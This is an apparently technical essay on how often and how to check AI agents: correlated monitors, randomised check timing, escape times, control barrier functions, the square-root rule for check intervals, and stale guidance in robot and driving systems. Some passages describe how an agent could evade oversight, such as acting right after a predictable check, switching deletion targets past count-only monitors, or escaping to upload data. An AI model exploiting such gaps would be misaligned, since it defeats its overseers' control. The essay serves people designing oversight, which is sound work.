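
σ² · ( r + (1 − r)/N )

where σ² is the variance of one monitor and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, five monitors bring the variance down to 60% of a single monitor's, and no number of monitors brings it below 50%. For example, five monitors that all parse the same audit log are no protection against a forged log. Having them look at different times doesn't help either, because a fixed bias affects every reading.

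Some violations are invisible to a given set of monitors. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count an agent's destructive operations without reading their targets. If the agent switches from deleting files on a scratch branch to deleting the same number on the main branch, the count stays the same. Adding more monitors of this kind would not detect the switch, but adding one that reads the targets would.

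A fixed schedule is also predictable, so an agent that knows the timing can misbehave just after a check. Nagaraj and Lee suggest dividing time into equal slots and checking at a random moment in each. Two consecutive checks can then be nearly two slots apart. To keep gaps within 50 steps, the invented agent's overseer would need 25-step slots, and so twice as many checks as on a fixed schedule. Completely random timing would be worse. With a check every 25 steps on average, the longest gap in a 500-step task would typically be around 75 steps.

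### Harm without warning

Nagaraj and Lee treat sudden, irreversible events separately from the gradual drift. In their model, such an event happens at an average rate Λ, and over a period T its probability is

P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

This probability of catastrophe is the same for every runtime policy, whatever the number of monitors, the alarm threshold or the checking schedule. Only a change made before the agent runs, such as removing the dangerous action, lowers it. In the coding illustration, the rate Λ is one event per day, which gives a 28% chance of catastrophe in eight hours of work.

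The result follows almost immediately from its assumptions, and Nagaraj and Lee present it as a corollary. They assume that the harmful act takes no time, that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that no intervention affects that rate or the agent's switches into the violating mode. These assumptions rule out one of the most useful things an overseer does, which is to stop an agent that already looks suspicious before it commits the harmful act.

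So the result covers harm that gives no warning, where even an instant response to the act comes too late. An example is an agent that works normally until it runs the command that drops the production database. The upload to GitHub falls outside the result because it came after an hour of searching for a way out.

The rule for the invented agent has the same limit, because no interval satisfies it if the escape time is shorter than the latency. An agent that holds the password to the production database has an escape time of one step, even if its usual mistakes are harmless. The schedule in the example offers a guarantee only if 60 steps is the *shortest* route to irreversible harm, rather than a typical one.

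### Stopping while recovery is still possible

An overseer that can measure how close an agent is to a limit can intervene early enough to allow for the time between checks. Suppose an agent may spend $100 in total and at most $1 per step, and the overseer checks every 30 steps, with each check taking 10 steps to take effect. If a check finds that the agent has spent $60, the overseer has to stop it then, because the agent could spend another $30 before the next check and $10 more before that check takes effect. With a check every 50 steps, the overseer would have to stop the agent at $40, so longer intervals leave less of the budget usable.

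Control engineers have a general version of this rule. A *control barrier function* is a quantity b that is positive while a system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. With continuous feedback, the controller allows only actions for which

db/dt + k·b ≥ 0

where k is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

With occasional checks, an action that satisfies this condition at the time of the check may violate it later, because the state moves on while the action stays the same. Suppose that for any given action the left-hand side can change by at most c per unit of time. The controller can then require a surplus at each check:

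db/dt + k·b ≥ c · (interval + latency)

Even in the worst case, the surplus lasts until the next action takes effect. The method needs a value for c and a measurable b. A robot's distance from a wall would work as b, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a piece of text is to disaster. For a coding agent, the method is probably best suited to countable things, such as money spent, messages sent or files deleted.

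Engineers also prepare a fallback controller. In the Simplex architecture, which Nagaraj and Lee cite as a precedent, a capable but unverified controller does the work, and a simpler one with proven safety takes over near the edge of the region where it can guarantee safety. If checks are occasional, the switch must happen early enough to allow for further movement during one interval plus one latency. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent might be to block all writes and restore the last snapshot. This works only if the snapshot is older than the mistake and nothing harmful has left the machine.

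A fallback can also protect against an overseer that doesn't respond. For example, each approval could expire 60 steps after the last log entry the overseer read, instead of staying in force when a call fails. If the approval was right, any harmful course of action started after that entry, so the agent stops before that course reaches 60 steps, even if every later call times out. Control Room works similarly, in that model output stops if the system itself goes down.

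### Approval, undo and slower agents

The remaining options change the agent's situation instead of the schedule. Nagaraj and Lee give examples for three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Approval first | Reversible actions | Dangerous action removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Approval gate | Work on a temporary branch | No production credentials, read-only files |
| Trading | Approval by the trading desk | Only assets that are easy to sell, with hedges | Hard limit on orders at the gateway |
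| Customer service | Human approval | Drafts only | No access to payments, personal data redacted |

An *approval gate* makes the agent wait for a check before it takes an irreversible action. A slow check then delays that action but cannot come too late to stop it. The gate is still a single check, so an overseer that misses 20% of harmful courses might approve a similar share of harmful actions. Gates are also becoming harder to limit to a few actions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

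More seriously, harm can build up from steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI says that when models run for hours, days or weeks, monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to follow the intent behind the whole sequence. An overseer who must approve a request should therefore also read the log that led up to it.

Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the argument that developers should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They write that restricting agents requires predicting their failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. This is a fair point, but it has less force for harm that comes without warning, because monitoring is too late to prevent it even when the failure is unexpected. A developer who can't predict how an agent will go wrong can often still list the irreversible things it has access to, which is enough to decide where gates should go. For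 everything else, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend putting most of the monitoring where the stakes are highest.

Making actions reversible lengthens the escape time. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 24 hours, the overseer has 43,200 of the invented agent's steps to notice a wrong deletion. A settlement delay similarly gives the overseer time to stop a payment. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention because somebody has to build them in before the agent runs. The delay must be longer than detection and reaction together for the overseer to act in time. Some harm can't be undone, though, since nobody can recall data that a stranger has copied.

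Slowing the agent gives the overseer more time per step. If the invented agent took 4 seconds per step instead of 2, the overseer's 20 seconds would cover 5 steps, and the maximum interval would rise from 50 steps (100 seconds) to 55 (220 seconds). The overseer could then check less than half as often. But to allow for a response that takes just over an hour, each step would have to last more than a minute, over 30 times as long as now. Slowing the agent also works only if the harm progresses with the agent's own steps. It wouldn't slow the harm from a leaked password, for example, because whoever finds the password can use it at full speed.

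An early experiment, from 2024, tested how delays affect a model's performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long obsolete, played the strategy game StarCraft II through a text interface. Against a hard computer opponent, the model won about half its games when the game paused for its answers and none when the game ran in real time. The experimenter then switched to the easiest opponent and added artificial delays to the model's answers, which already took about 6 seconds. With enough delay, the model lost to that opponent too. The experimenter judged the model's individual decisions sound, but it couldn't respond to attacks in time.

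A commenter objected that the model had never trained at these speeds. A player that had learned to play slowly would rely on automatic defences and long-term strategy, so the slowed model looked weaker, and therefore safer, than it could have been. The experimenter replied that future reasoning models might work out such a strategy without training. The objection also applies to escape times. A developer who slows an agent and measures how many steps it needs to do irreversible harm may overestimate the number, because an agent that had adapted to the slower pace could do more with each step.

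## The cheapest fixed interval between checks

An overseer that checks the invented coding agent every 50 steps can still prevent irreversible harm, but that limit doesn't determine how much checking is worthwhile. Each check has a cost, and so does each step the agent spends on a wrong course. Checking more often adds to the cost of oversight but reduces the number of wasted steps. A short calculation gives the fixed interval with the lowest total cost.

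### The square-root rule

Suppose each check causes a loss of c, the agent goes wrong with probability p at each step, and each step spent wrong causes a loss of w, with losses measured in agent steps. The agent stays wrong until a check finds the mistake. With a check every k steps, the checks cause an average loss of c/k per step.

The cost of mistakes takes a little longer to work out. The agent goes wrong in a given interval with probability of about pk, as long as pk is small. The mistake is equally likely to start anywhere in the interval, so on average it lasts k/2 steps and costs wk/2. The expected loss per interval is therefore pk · wk/2, and dividing by k gives wpk/2 per step. The total is

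C(k) = c/k + wpk/2

Multiplying the two terms gives cwp/2, whatever the interval. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the cheapest interval is the one at which checks and mistakes cost the same:

k = √( 2c / (wp) )

The invented agent has c = 20, p = 0.001 and w = 4, which gives an interval of √10,000, or 100 steps. Checks then use 0.2 agent steps per step of work and mistakes use another 0.2, so together they add 40% to the steps the work takes. (An exact calculation, which assumes the agent can go wrong only once per interval, gives about 103 steps.) Equal spacing is best when p is constant, because the loss in an interval grows with the square of its length. For example, intervals of 50 and 150 steps lose 25% more to mistakes than two intervals of 100.

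Because of the square root, the interval changes less than its inputs do. If a new model goes wrong a quarter as often, its overseer should check half as often.

Ford Harris published the rule in 1913 for factories deciding how many parts to make in each batch, given a fixed set-up cost per batch and the cost of storing stock. In 1974, J. W. Young derived a version for computers that save their work in case of a crash. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give Young's version as √(2 × average time between failures × time to save).

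*When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) derives the rule for robots in which a slow model guides a fast one, but describes w as the cost of task failure. In the formula, w has to be the cost of each step that a mistake goes uncorrected. If a failed task wastes 500 agent steps, setting w to 500 gives a check every 9 steps instead of every 100. If a mistake cost a fixed amount however long it lasted, finding it sooner would save nothing, and the cheapest schedule would have no checks.

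The planted-error test for how damage grows also gives an estimate of w. If 10 steps on the wrong course take 5 steps to repair, w is 1.5, because each wrong step is itself wasted and adds half a step of repair. With the other numbers unchanged, the best interval would then be 163 steps.

The rule also works in reverse, giving the error rate at which an existing schedule would be optimal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before intervention. If each check is equivalent to 20 agent steps, a ten-step interval is optimal only if wp is 0.4. If each wrong step loses the equivalent of 4 agent steps, the agent would have to get one step in ten wrong. Some of these agents may be that unreliable, but their developers may also be guarding against irreversible harm or checking more often than they need to.

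### Latency and the cost of the 50-step limit

If the agent keeps working during a check, every mistake lasts longer by the overseer latency L. This adds wpL to the cost per step, which raises the invented agent's total by 0.04 to 0.44. The cheapest interval stays at 100 steps because the addition is the same for every interval. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) reports the same result for computers that save their work, where the time it takes to detect an error doesn't change the best interval, to a first approximation.

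This holds only if latency is short compared with the time between mistakes. OpenAI allows half an hour for raising an alert, which is 900 steps for the invented agent. With that latency, an overseer that handled one check at a time would leave the agent off course more than half the time. For saved work, Saxena and colleagues find that when detection takes very long, the best interval is at least as long as the detection time.

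Latency does change the interval if the agent waits for the overseer, because the wait adds to the cost of each check. If an idle step costs as much as a working one, c rises from 20 to 30, the cheapest interval becomes 122 steps, and the total cost is 0.49 instead of 0.44. An idle step may cost less, however, because an idle agent uses no tokens. Waiting is cheaper for the invented agent if an idle step costs less than about 0.42 of a working step.

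The interval with the lowest overhead is 100 steps, twice the 50-step limit. Checking every 50 steps adds an overhead of 0.4 agent steps per step of the task for checks and 0.1 for mistakes. The limit therefore raises the total, excluding latency, from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds 50 agent steps over a 500-step task. Based on overhead alone, a developer should use a measure that lengthens the escape time enough to allow a check every 100 steps only if the measure adds no more than 50 agent steps per task.

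### How much precision is worth paying for

An overseer that uses γ times the cheapest interval multiplies the cost by

½ · (γ + 1/γ)

For the invented agent, this gives the following costs, before latency.

| Interval (steps) | Cost per step | Compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.85 | +113% |
| 50 | 0.50 | +25% |
| 71 | 0.42 | +6% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 141 | 0.42 | +6% |
| 200 | 0.50 | +25% |
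| 400 | 0.85 | +113% |

The cost curve is flat near its minimum because a slightly longer interval saves almost as much on checks as it loses to mistakes. Factory managers rely on the same property when they round an order to a convenient size. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. Someone who thinks a check costs twice as much as it does will choose an interval 1.41 times too long, which raises the cost by only about 6%. A twofold error in p or w raises it by the same amount. A tenfold error raises it by 74%, so the estimates have to be roughly right.

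A rough range for p is often enough to choose a good interval. If p is between 0.0005 and 0.002, the cheapest interval is between 71 and 141 steps, and checking every 100 steps costs at most about 6% more than the minimum.

Zhang also chose intervals for simulated tasks from measurements of how quickly guidance lost its value. With 200 measurements at each age of the guidance, the chosen interval performed up to 7.8% worse than the best one. With 20,000 measurements, it performed at most 2.0% worse. Identifying the best of 16 candidate intervals was much harder. With 2,000 trial runs spread evenly over the candidates, the chance of finding it was between 33% and 61%, depending on the task. Most misses matter little, because the interval chosen by mistake usually performs nearly as well.

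### A test with a language model

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a version of the rule in which the agent returns to the last approved point and repeats the whole interval if a check finds a mistake. The loss is then k steps wherever the mistake occurred. When mistakes and checks both add little time, the best interval is roughly √(c/p). For the invented agent, this approximation gives 141 steps, and their exact formula gives 132.

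In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. A program checked the results perfectly, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Using separate calibration data, they predicted that the total number of calls would be lowest with a check every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The measured totals were lowest at the same intervals. For a check every 4 steps, counted as 1 call, they predicted a total of 24.4 calls and measured 24.2.

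The match at the highest price is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives costs for 8 and 16 steps that differ by less than 1%. The experiment also met the rule's hardest requirements by design, with a perfect checker and work that the agent could repeat. It provides good evidence that the arithmetic works for a language model, but little evidence about a coding agent whose mistakes are hard to recognise or undo.

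### What a check costs in practice

Zhang compares three robot systems by the ratio of the time one slow call takes to the time one fast step takes. In Fast-in-Slow, the slow call refreshes a summary of the scene inside the same model. In Hume, a separate vision-language model chooses among candidate actions. RoboICL calls a large language model over the internet for a plan.

| System | Slow call | Fast step | Cost ratio | Basis |
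|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-in-Slow | 52 ms | 55 ms | 0.95 | Zhang's measurement |
| Hume | 250 ms | 11 ms | about 22 | Published update rates |
| RoboICL | 36 to 52 s | 40 ms | about 1,000 | Reported call times |

The best interval depends on these ratios, how often the agent goes wrong, and how much is lost when it does. With the invented agent's values for the last two, a ratio of 0.95 gives a check every 22 steps and a total loss of 0.09 agent steps per step. Doubling the interval would add only about 0.02 to that loss, so a rough guess is good enough. Fast-in-Slow tried refreshing at intervals from 1 to 8 steps and chose 4, which seems about as much effort as the problem deserves.

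At Hume's ratio, which is close to the invented agent's ratio of 20, the cheapest interval is about 105 steps and the total cost is 0.42. A twofold error in the interval adds about 0.1 to that total, or a tenth of the cost of the agent's own work, so p and w are worth measuring to within a factor of about two at this ratio.

At a ratio of 1,000, the rule gives 707 steps, but the agent would often go wrong well before then, so the assumption that pk is small no longer holds. An exact calculation gives about 960 steps and a total cost of 2.5. One check would cost as much as two of the invented agent's 500-step tasks, so on cost alone the overseer should not check such a task at all. When each check costs this much, it makes sense to reduce that cost or reserve checks for the moments that need them, instead of only adjusting a fixed interval.

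The ratio depends on the set-up as much as on the models. Zhang ran a robot policy and a slower vision-language model on the same graphics card. The ratio was 1.5 when the slower model replied with one sentence and 7.2 when it described the scene and then gave a plan. By the square-root rule, the longer reply more than doubles the cheapest interval. These ratios measure only time, so a team that pays for tokens or for a reviewer's hours should calculate the ratio in money.

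If an overseer reads only what the agent has done since the last check, the amount of reading per agent step is the same at any interval, so only the fixed part of the check belongs under the square root. Suppose the invented agent's check takes 20 agent steps at an interval of 100, and 15 of those go to reading the 100 steps of log. The fixed part is then 5, and the cheapest interval falls to 50 steps, which is exactly the safety limit. If the whole check grows in proportion to the interval, as Zhao and colleagues note for their version, the best schedule checks every step.

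A human reviewer may instead have to reread all the work so far, so that each review takes longer than the last. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that in this case the intervals between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter as the task goes on. They assume that the number of reviews is fixed and that the agent's drift from what the user wants depends only on the time since the last review. If the time needed to check the invented agent rose from 10 to 40 agent steps over a task, the square-root rule would lengthen the interval from 71 steps to 141.

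### When error rates are unknown

A team that knows how risky the work has been since the last check, but not how risky it will become, can keep a running total of expected loss and check when the total reaches the cost of a check. At each step, the total grows by w times the probability that the agent is off course. At the invented agent's constant error rate, the total reaches the cost of a check, 20, after 100 steps, which is the same interval as before. If the work is four times as risky, it reaches 20 after 50 steps.

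This break-even rule costs at most about twice as much as the best schedule chosen with full knowledge of the future. Each interval costs 2c, with c from expected loss and c from the check. Over the same interval, any other schedule either includes a check, which costs c, or leaves the same mistakes uncorrected, which costs at least c.

*Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) describes the same problem in computer networks. A receiver must decide when to confirm that data packets have arrived, and one confirmation covers all the packets waiting. If the receiver confirms whenever the accumulated penalty for waiting equals the penalty for a confirmation, its total penalty is at most twice that of the best schedule. No rule without randomness can guarantee a lower ratio. Randomising the threshold lowers the ratio to about 1.58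 on average.

Unlike a network, which can detect waiting packets, an overseer can't see a mistake until it checks. Zhang calls the break-even rule "model-free", but it still requires knowing how many agent steps a check takes and how fast expected loss builds up, which already includes the error rate. The guarantee holds without knowledge of the future, but a bad estimate of present conditions can break it. For example, if a cautious team assumed that every unchecked step is wrong, the invented agent's running total would reach 20 after 5 steps. Checks alone would then use the equivalent of 4 agent steps per step, ten times the lowest possible total.

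A team with no estimate of the error rate p can choose the schedule with the smallest worst-case loss. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a solution of this kind. If the invented agent's task lasts 500 steps and the agent goes wrong at most once, the first check should come after about 68 steps, and each later interval should be 5 steps shorter than the one before. The intervals shrink because a late mistake adds to the time already lost to earlier checks, so the overseer has to find it sooner to keep the total down. With 14 checks, the total loss from checks and mistakes is at most 293 agent steps, compared with 400 for the best fixed interval. But if the agent makes no mistakes, the 14 checks still lose 280 agent steps, while checking every 100 steps would lose only 100. Because not knowing p can lead to this much extra checking, measuring it even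 roughly is probably worthwhile.

### Where the rule fails

The derivation assumes that a check finds any mistake already made. If the overseer independently misses a fraction b of mistakes at each check, some mistakes last for several intervals. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives a formula for this case that multiplies the interval by √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). If the overseer misses 20% of mistakes at each check, the invented agent's interval falls from 100 steps to 82.

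Checks are worth less if the agent corrects its own mistakes, as the household agents in Song and Cai's experiments often did. Suppose the agent has a constant chance of recovering at each step. Checking then saves money only if an uncorrected mistake lasts longer, on average, than

√( c / (wp) )

If the invented agent usually recovers from a mistake in fewer than 71 steps, the cheapest schedule has no checks, although the risk of irreversible harm may still require them. A developer who counts every mistake in the logs, including those the agent soon fixed, will overestimate the value of checking.

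Loss can also grow faster than linearly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes mistakes that the agent keeps and reuses from cascades, in which one mistake influences several later steps. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the time spent wrong, and 50 wrong steps still lose the equivalent of 200 agent steps. The formula for the best interval then has a cube root, and the interval falls to 72 steps. Doubling the best interval raises the combined loss from checks and mistakes by 67% instead of 25%, so an overseer who is in doubt should check too often rather than too rarely.

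*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related choice, the share of an agent's actions that someone reviews. If mistakes don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether an unreviewed action costs more or less than a review. If mistakes spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the book's example, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, and over 90% when the harm is 80% of that cost.

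Error rates can also change during a task. If the overseer knows in advance how they will change, it can apply the square-root rule to the current rate. Kaio and Osaki give the example of a machine that becomes more likely to fail with age, where a check costs 20 and each unit of undetected failure costs 1. The best schedule makes the first check after 123 time units, the second 77 later and the third 70 after that. The square-root rule costs less than 0.5% more than the best schedule, and the best fixed interval, about 88 units, costs about 5% more. A fixed schedule therefore adds little cost when the error rate changes gradually and predictably.

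Changes in the error rate that depend on what the agent is doing are harder to plan for. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between arithmetic problems, even though the average rate was enough to predict the cheapest interval. If the error rate always stays between two known values, the expected cost of a given interval still lies between the costs that their rollback formula gives for those values.

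## How guidance goes stale between checks

The square-root rule counts the steps an agent spends on a wrong course before a check ends it. Guidance can also become wrong while the agent follows it correctly, because the situation changes. For example, an overseer who reads the invented coding agent's log at step 30 might tell it to fix line 212 of a file, but the advice arrives at step 40. If the agent has inserted code above that line in the meantime, line 212 now contains different code.

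Guidance goes stale for three reasons. The overseer takes time to think, so its guidance is already 10 steps old when it takes effect. The guidance then stays in force until the next check replaces it. Finally, guidance goes stale sooner if it depends on details that change quickly, such as line numbers, than if it depends on things that rarely change, such as what the user asked for. A faster overseer or more frequent checks can reduce staleness, but neither helps much if the details change within a few steps.

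### The age of guidance

Engineers who study communication networks measure staleness by the *age of information*. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, define it as the time since the newest message that has arrived was created. For an overseer, this is the same as staleness:

age(t) = t − (start of the latest check whose result has taken effect)

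Plotted over time, the age looks like the teeth of a saw, with a drop whenever new guidance takes effect. On a fixed schedule, its maximum is the latency plus the interval, as before, and its mean is lower:

mean age = latency + interval/2

The invented agent's overseer has a latency of 10 steps, which gives these values.

| Interval (steps) | Mean age (steps) | Maximum age (steps) |
|---|---|---|
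| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 50 | 35 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 110 |

The escape time limits the maximum age of the guidance, while the mean age determines the loss from mistakes. With a check every 100 steps, the mean age is 60. Multiplying that by the chance of going wrong (0.001) and the loss from a wrong step (4) gives a loss of 0.24 per step. The checks add 0.2, so the total is 0.44, the same as before.

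An overseer that handles one check at a time can't bring the average age of its guidance below one and a half times its latency, however often it checks. If each check took half an hour, the guidance would be at least 45 minutes old on average, which is 1,350 steps for the hypothetical agent.

### Why it can be better to wait

Checking as often as possible doesn't always keep guidance freshest. Sun and colleagues study a sensor that reports a drifting signal to a distant receiver. Each report takes a random time to arrive, and the channel carries one at a time. The signal is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk that is equally likely to move up or down at any moment. The receiver's best guess is the last value it received, and the expected squared error of that guess equals that value's age, in suitable units. So if the sensor has to choose its reporting times without looking at the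 signal, it minimises the error by minimising the average age.

Sun and colleagues prove that the sensor should never take a new reading while an earlier one is still on its way, because the new reading would go out of date while it waited in the queue. Suppose the invented agent sent its overseer a log every 8 steps, but each log took 10 steps to read. Unread logs would pile up, and after 500 steps the overseer would be giving advice based on a log 108 steps old.

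Leaving the channel idle for a while after a report arrives can also keep guidance fresher. Suppose the overseer answers a random half of its checks almost instantly and takes 20 steps over the other half, so the average latency is still 10. If each check starts as soon as the previous one ends, the guidance is 20 steps old on average. If the overseer instead waits 8 steps after each instant answer, the average age falls to 18.3 steps, even though checks now start every 14 steps on average instead of every 10. A check that starts right after an instant answer reads almost the same log again. If that check turns out to be slow, the overseer spends 20 steps on information it already had.

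When latency never varies, waiting doesn't reduce the average age, but it can still reduce the error if something watches the signal between reports. Sun and colleagues show that the best rule is then to report when the signal has moved a certain distance from its last reported value, but to wait for any report in transit to arrive before sending another. For a pure random walk and a constant latency of 10 steps, this rule sends a report about every 16 steps on average, and the squared error is about 7% lower than when reporting every 10 steps. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023) finds that a threshold on the current error is still the best rule when channel conditions vary.

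A coding agent's work isn't a random walk, so these percentages don't apply to it. The advice not to queue checks probably still applies, and so does the advice to pause after a quick answer, since response times can vary a lot when an overseer runs on a shared service.

### Measuring what age costs

Older guidance is a problem only if it leads to worse results. A *staleness curve* plots the agent's performance against the age of its guidance to show how much worse the results get.

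Logs alone can't show whether stale guidance causes failures, because a run that is going badly also changes how often the robot requests guidance. Zhang analysed 929 recorded runs of RoboICL, the robot system that calls a large language model over the internet. The robot executed an average of 12.3 steps per call in failed runs and 9.8 in successful ones, which suggests that stale guidance causes failures. On long tasks, however, guidance was staler in the successful runs, at 14.3 steps per call compared with 13.2 in the failed runs.

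A controlled test gives the agent guidance of a known age and measures how much worse the agent performs. Zhang ran such a test on Fast-in-Slow, a model whose slow part passes an internal summary of the scene to its fast part. After fine-tuning the model on simulated tasks, Zhang replayed 16 recorded demonstrations that were not in the training data. For each frame, the fast part produced one action from a fresh summary and another from an older one. The error, measured as the squared difference between the model's action and the recorded one, averaged about 2.4.

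| Age of the summary (fast steps) | Change in action error | Squared change in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| 8 | −0.25 | 0.90 |

The summary drifted steadily, much as a random walk would, but replacing a summary up to eight steps old with a fresher one brought no benefit. Refreshing every 8 steps instead of every step cut the average time per step from 107.6 to 50.8 milliseconds. On this evidence, the system should refresh at the longest interval tested.

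A flat curve could also mean that the fast part ignores the summary. To rule this out, Zhang swapped in a summary from a different task, which raised the error by 0.275, or 11%. The error also fell by 0.25 when the summary was eight steps old, so Zhang's claim that the swap had ten times the effect of any staleness isn't quite right. There is no obvious reason why older summaries should produce better actions. The test found no sign that age does harm, but 16 episodes are too few to prove that it is harmless. Replaying demonstrations also prevents the robot's own errors from changing what it sees next, so the test can't show whether small errors build up.

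Zhang tried to test this by letting the robot act for itself, with a refresh every step or every four steps, and repeated the attempt after a second kind of fine-tuning. The runs ended within 23 steps because the robot tried to move its arm to places it couldn't reach. It never completed a task at either interval, so the results can't be used to measure the effect of staleness.

The effect of stale guidance can be hard to detect in a weak agent when the measure is success rate. If a coding agent solves 80% of its tasks with fresh advice and 60% with old advice, the difference is easy to see. An agent that solves only 3% with fresh advice can lose at most three percentage points, and a test on 100 tasks would probably miss that drop. Zhang therefore recommends checking that the fast-acting agent is competent before comparing oversight schedules.

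A developer could run the same kind of test on a coding agent by saving its state at step 100 of many tasks. The overseer would write separate advice from the log up to step 100, 90, 70 or 40, and the agent would continue from step 100 with one of these versions. Some runs would instead receive advice meant for a different task. If those runs succeed as often as the others, the agent isn't using the advice, so the advice's age can't matter.

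### Getting an agent used to old guidance

Stale guidance can sharply lower a competent robot's success rate. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured success on a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. A vision-language model interprets the scene, and a faster network plans the arm's movements every half second. The robot succeeded in 97.5% of runs when the vision-language model refreshed its interpretation every 0.2 seconds, but in only 61.4% when it refreshed every 2 seconds.

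Leap-VLA addresses stale guidance partly by keeping fast-changing information away from the slow model. Some robot systems put the robot's joint positions in the slow model's prompt, so its output is wrong as soon as the arm moves. Leap-VLA instead gives the slow model only the instruction and a camera image, and sends joint positions and new images directly to the fast network.

The researchers also changed how they trained the robot. They paired current situations with interpretations up to 2 seconds old, told the fast network how old each interpretation was, and blanked out part of the old image, with a larger blank for older images. Each row of the table adds the next of these changes to the row above.

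| Training | Success, refresh every 1 s | Success, refresh every 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh interpretations only | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| Old interpretations included | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Age given to the fast network | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| Old images partly blanked out | 95.9% | 95.5% |

Most of the recovery came from training on old interpretations. The low score in the first row is therefore due more to the agent never having encountered stale guidance than to the loss of information the task needed. All four rows compare changes in training, so they don't show how much it helped to keep joint positions out of the prompt.

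Yang and colleagues tested the full method, which refreshes the slow model's guidance every four control steps, on real robots against a version that ran the slow model at every step. In 50 trials of each task, the full method's success rate was the same on four tasks and 4 to 6 percentage points lower on the other three. The method has only been trained and tested with guidance up to 2 seconds old, and the tasks involve few things that move on their own.

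For a coding agent, the easiest of these measures is to state how old the guidance is. The overseer can begin a message by noting that it is based on the log up to step 30. An agent that reads it at step 40 can then check whether its last ten steps have already dealt with the problem. This works only if the agent checks, which Leap-VLA's network had to learn to do from examples.

### Sending guidance before the overseer has finished

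A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and its internal state may contain useful information long before the answer is complete. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, use this early information to guide a simulated robot that follows spoken-style directions through rooms full of walking people. A model with 8 billion parameters interprets the directions, and a fast planner steers. The planner receives the model's internal state after each token and updates its route without waiting for the complete answer.

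| | Wait for the full answer | Stream each token |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the goal | 24.8% | 34.8% |
| Average time until an update | 0.788 s | 0.185 s |
| Average distance people walk in that time | 0.213 m | 0.050 m |
| Rate of collisions with people | 29.7% | 29.3% |

Collisions barely changed, probably because the planner uses its own current camera images to avoid people and relies on the slow model mainly to find the way.

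Streaming shortens the time until an update proportionally more than it reduces the age of the guidance, because every token of an answer depends on the images that the model received at the start. If the model takes 0.788 seconds per answer and begins the next one immediately, streaming cuts the time until an update by three quarters but only halves the average age of the images behind the guidance, from about 1.2 seconds to 0.6 seconds by the sawtooth formula.

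Streaming would help the invented coding agent less, because its guidance ages mostly during the interval between checks. With a check every 50 steps, getting useful advice after 3 steps instead of 10 would lower the mean age from 35 steps to 28. Partial text is also riskier than the internal states that the robot's planner learned to interpret. An agent that acted on "delete the old tests" before the overseer added "once the new ones pass" would be worse off than one that waited.

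Many simulators stop the clock while a model computes its next action, so a benchmark can easily hide staleness. When Hu and colleagues let people keep walking during that time, every navigation method they tested did worse. The success rate of one method, NaVid, fell from 36.4% to 25.4%.

### When to reuse guidance and when to drop it

Guidance goes stale faster at some times than at others. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a simulated driving system where a language model advises a fast planner, and defines three kinds of interval.

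- In an *equivalent interval*, a new call to the language model would return nearly the same guidance, so it would be redundant.
- An *effective interval* is the time during which the planner uses a piece of guidance before replacing it.
- In a *failure interval*, calling the language model makes the driving worse than not calling it.

Guidance is stale if the car still uses it long after its equivalent interval has ended. In one example on a straight road, at ten frames a second, the guidance from the first frame remained equivalent for about 25 frames. For the next 15 frames, the language model's advice was harmful. A car that called the model at every frame collided, while one that called it at only three of about 150 frames did not.

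Ang and colleagues trained a small network, the gate, to choose at each frame whether to call the language model, reuse its last guidance, or drop that guidance and let the fast planner drive alone. They tested it on difficult traffic scenes and scored the driving on safety, comfort and progress.

| Schedule | Driving score | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Call at every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 s |
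| Call every 5 frames | 64.27 | 0.32 s |
| Gate | 67.28 | 0.32 s |

The gate called the language model at about 19% of frames, nearly as often as the schedule that called it every five frames, so its advantage came from calling at better moments and dropping bad guidance. A gate that could not drop guidance scored 66.71, which suggests most of the advantage came from the timing.

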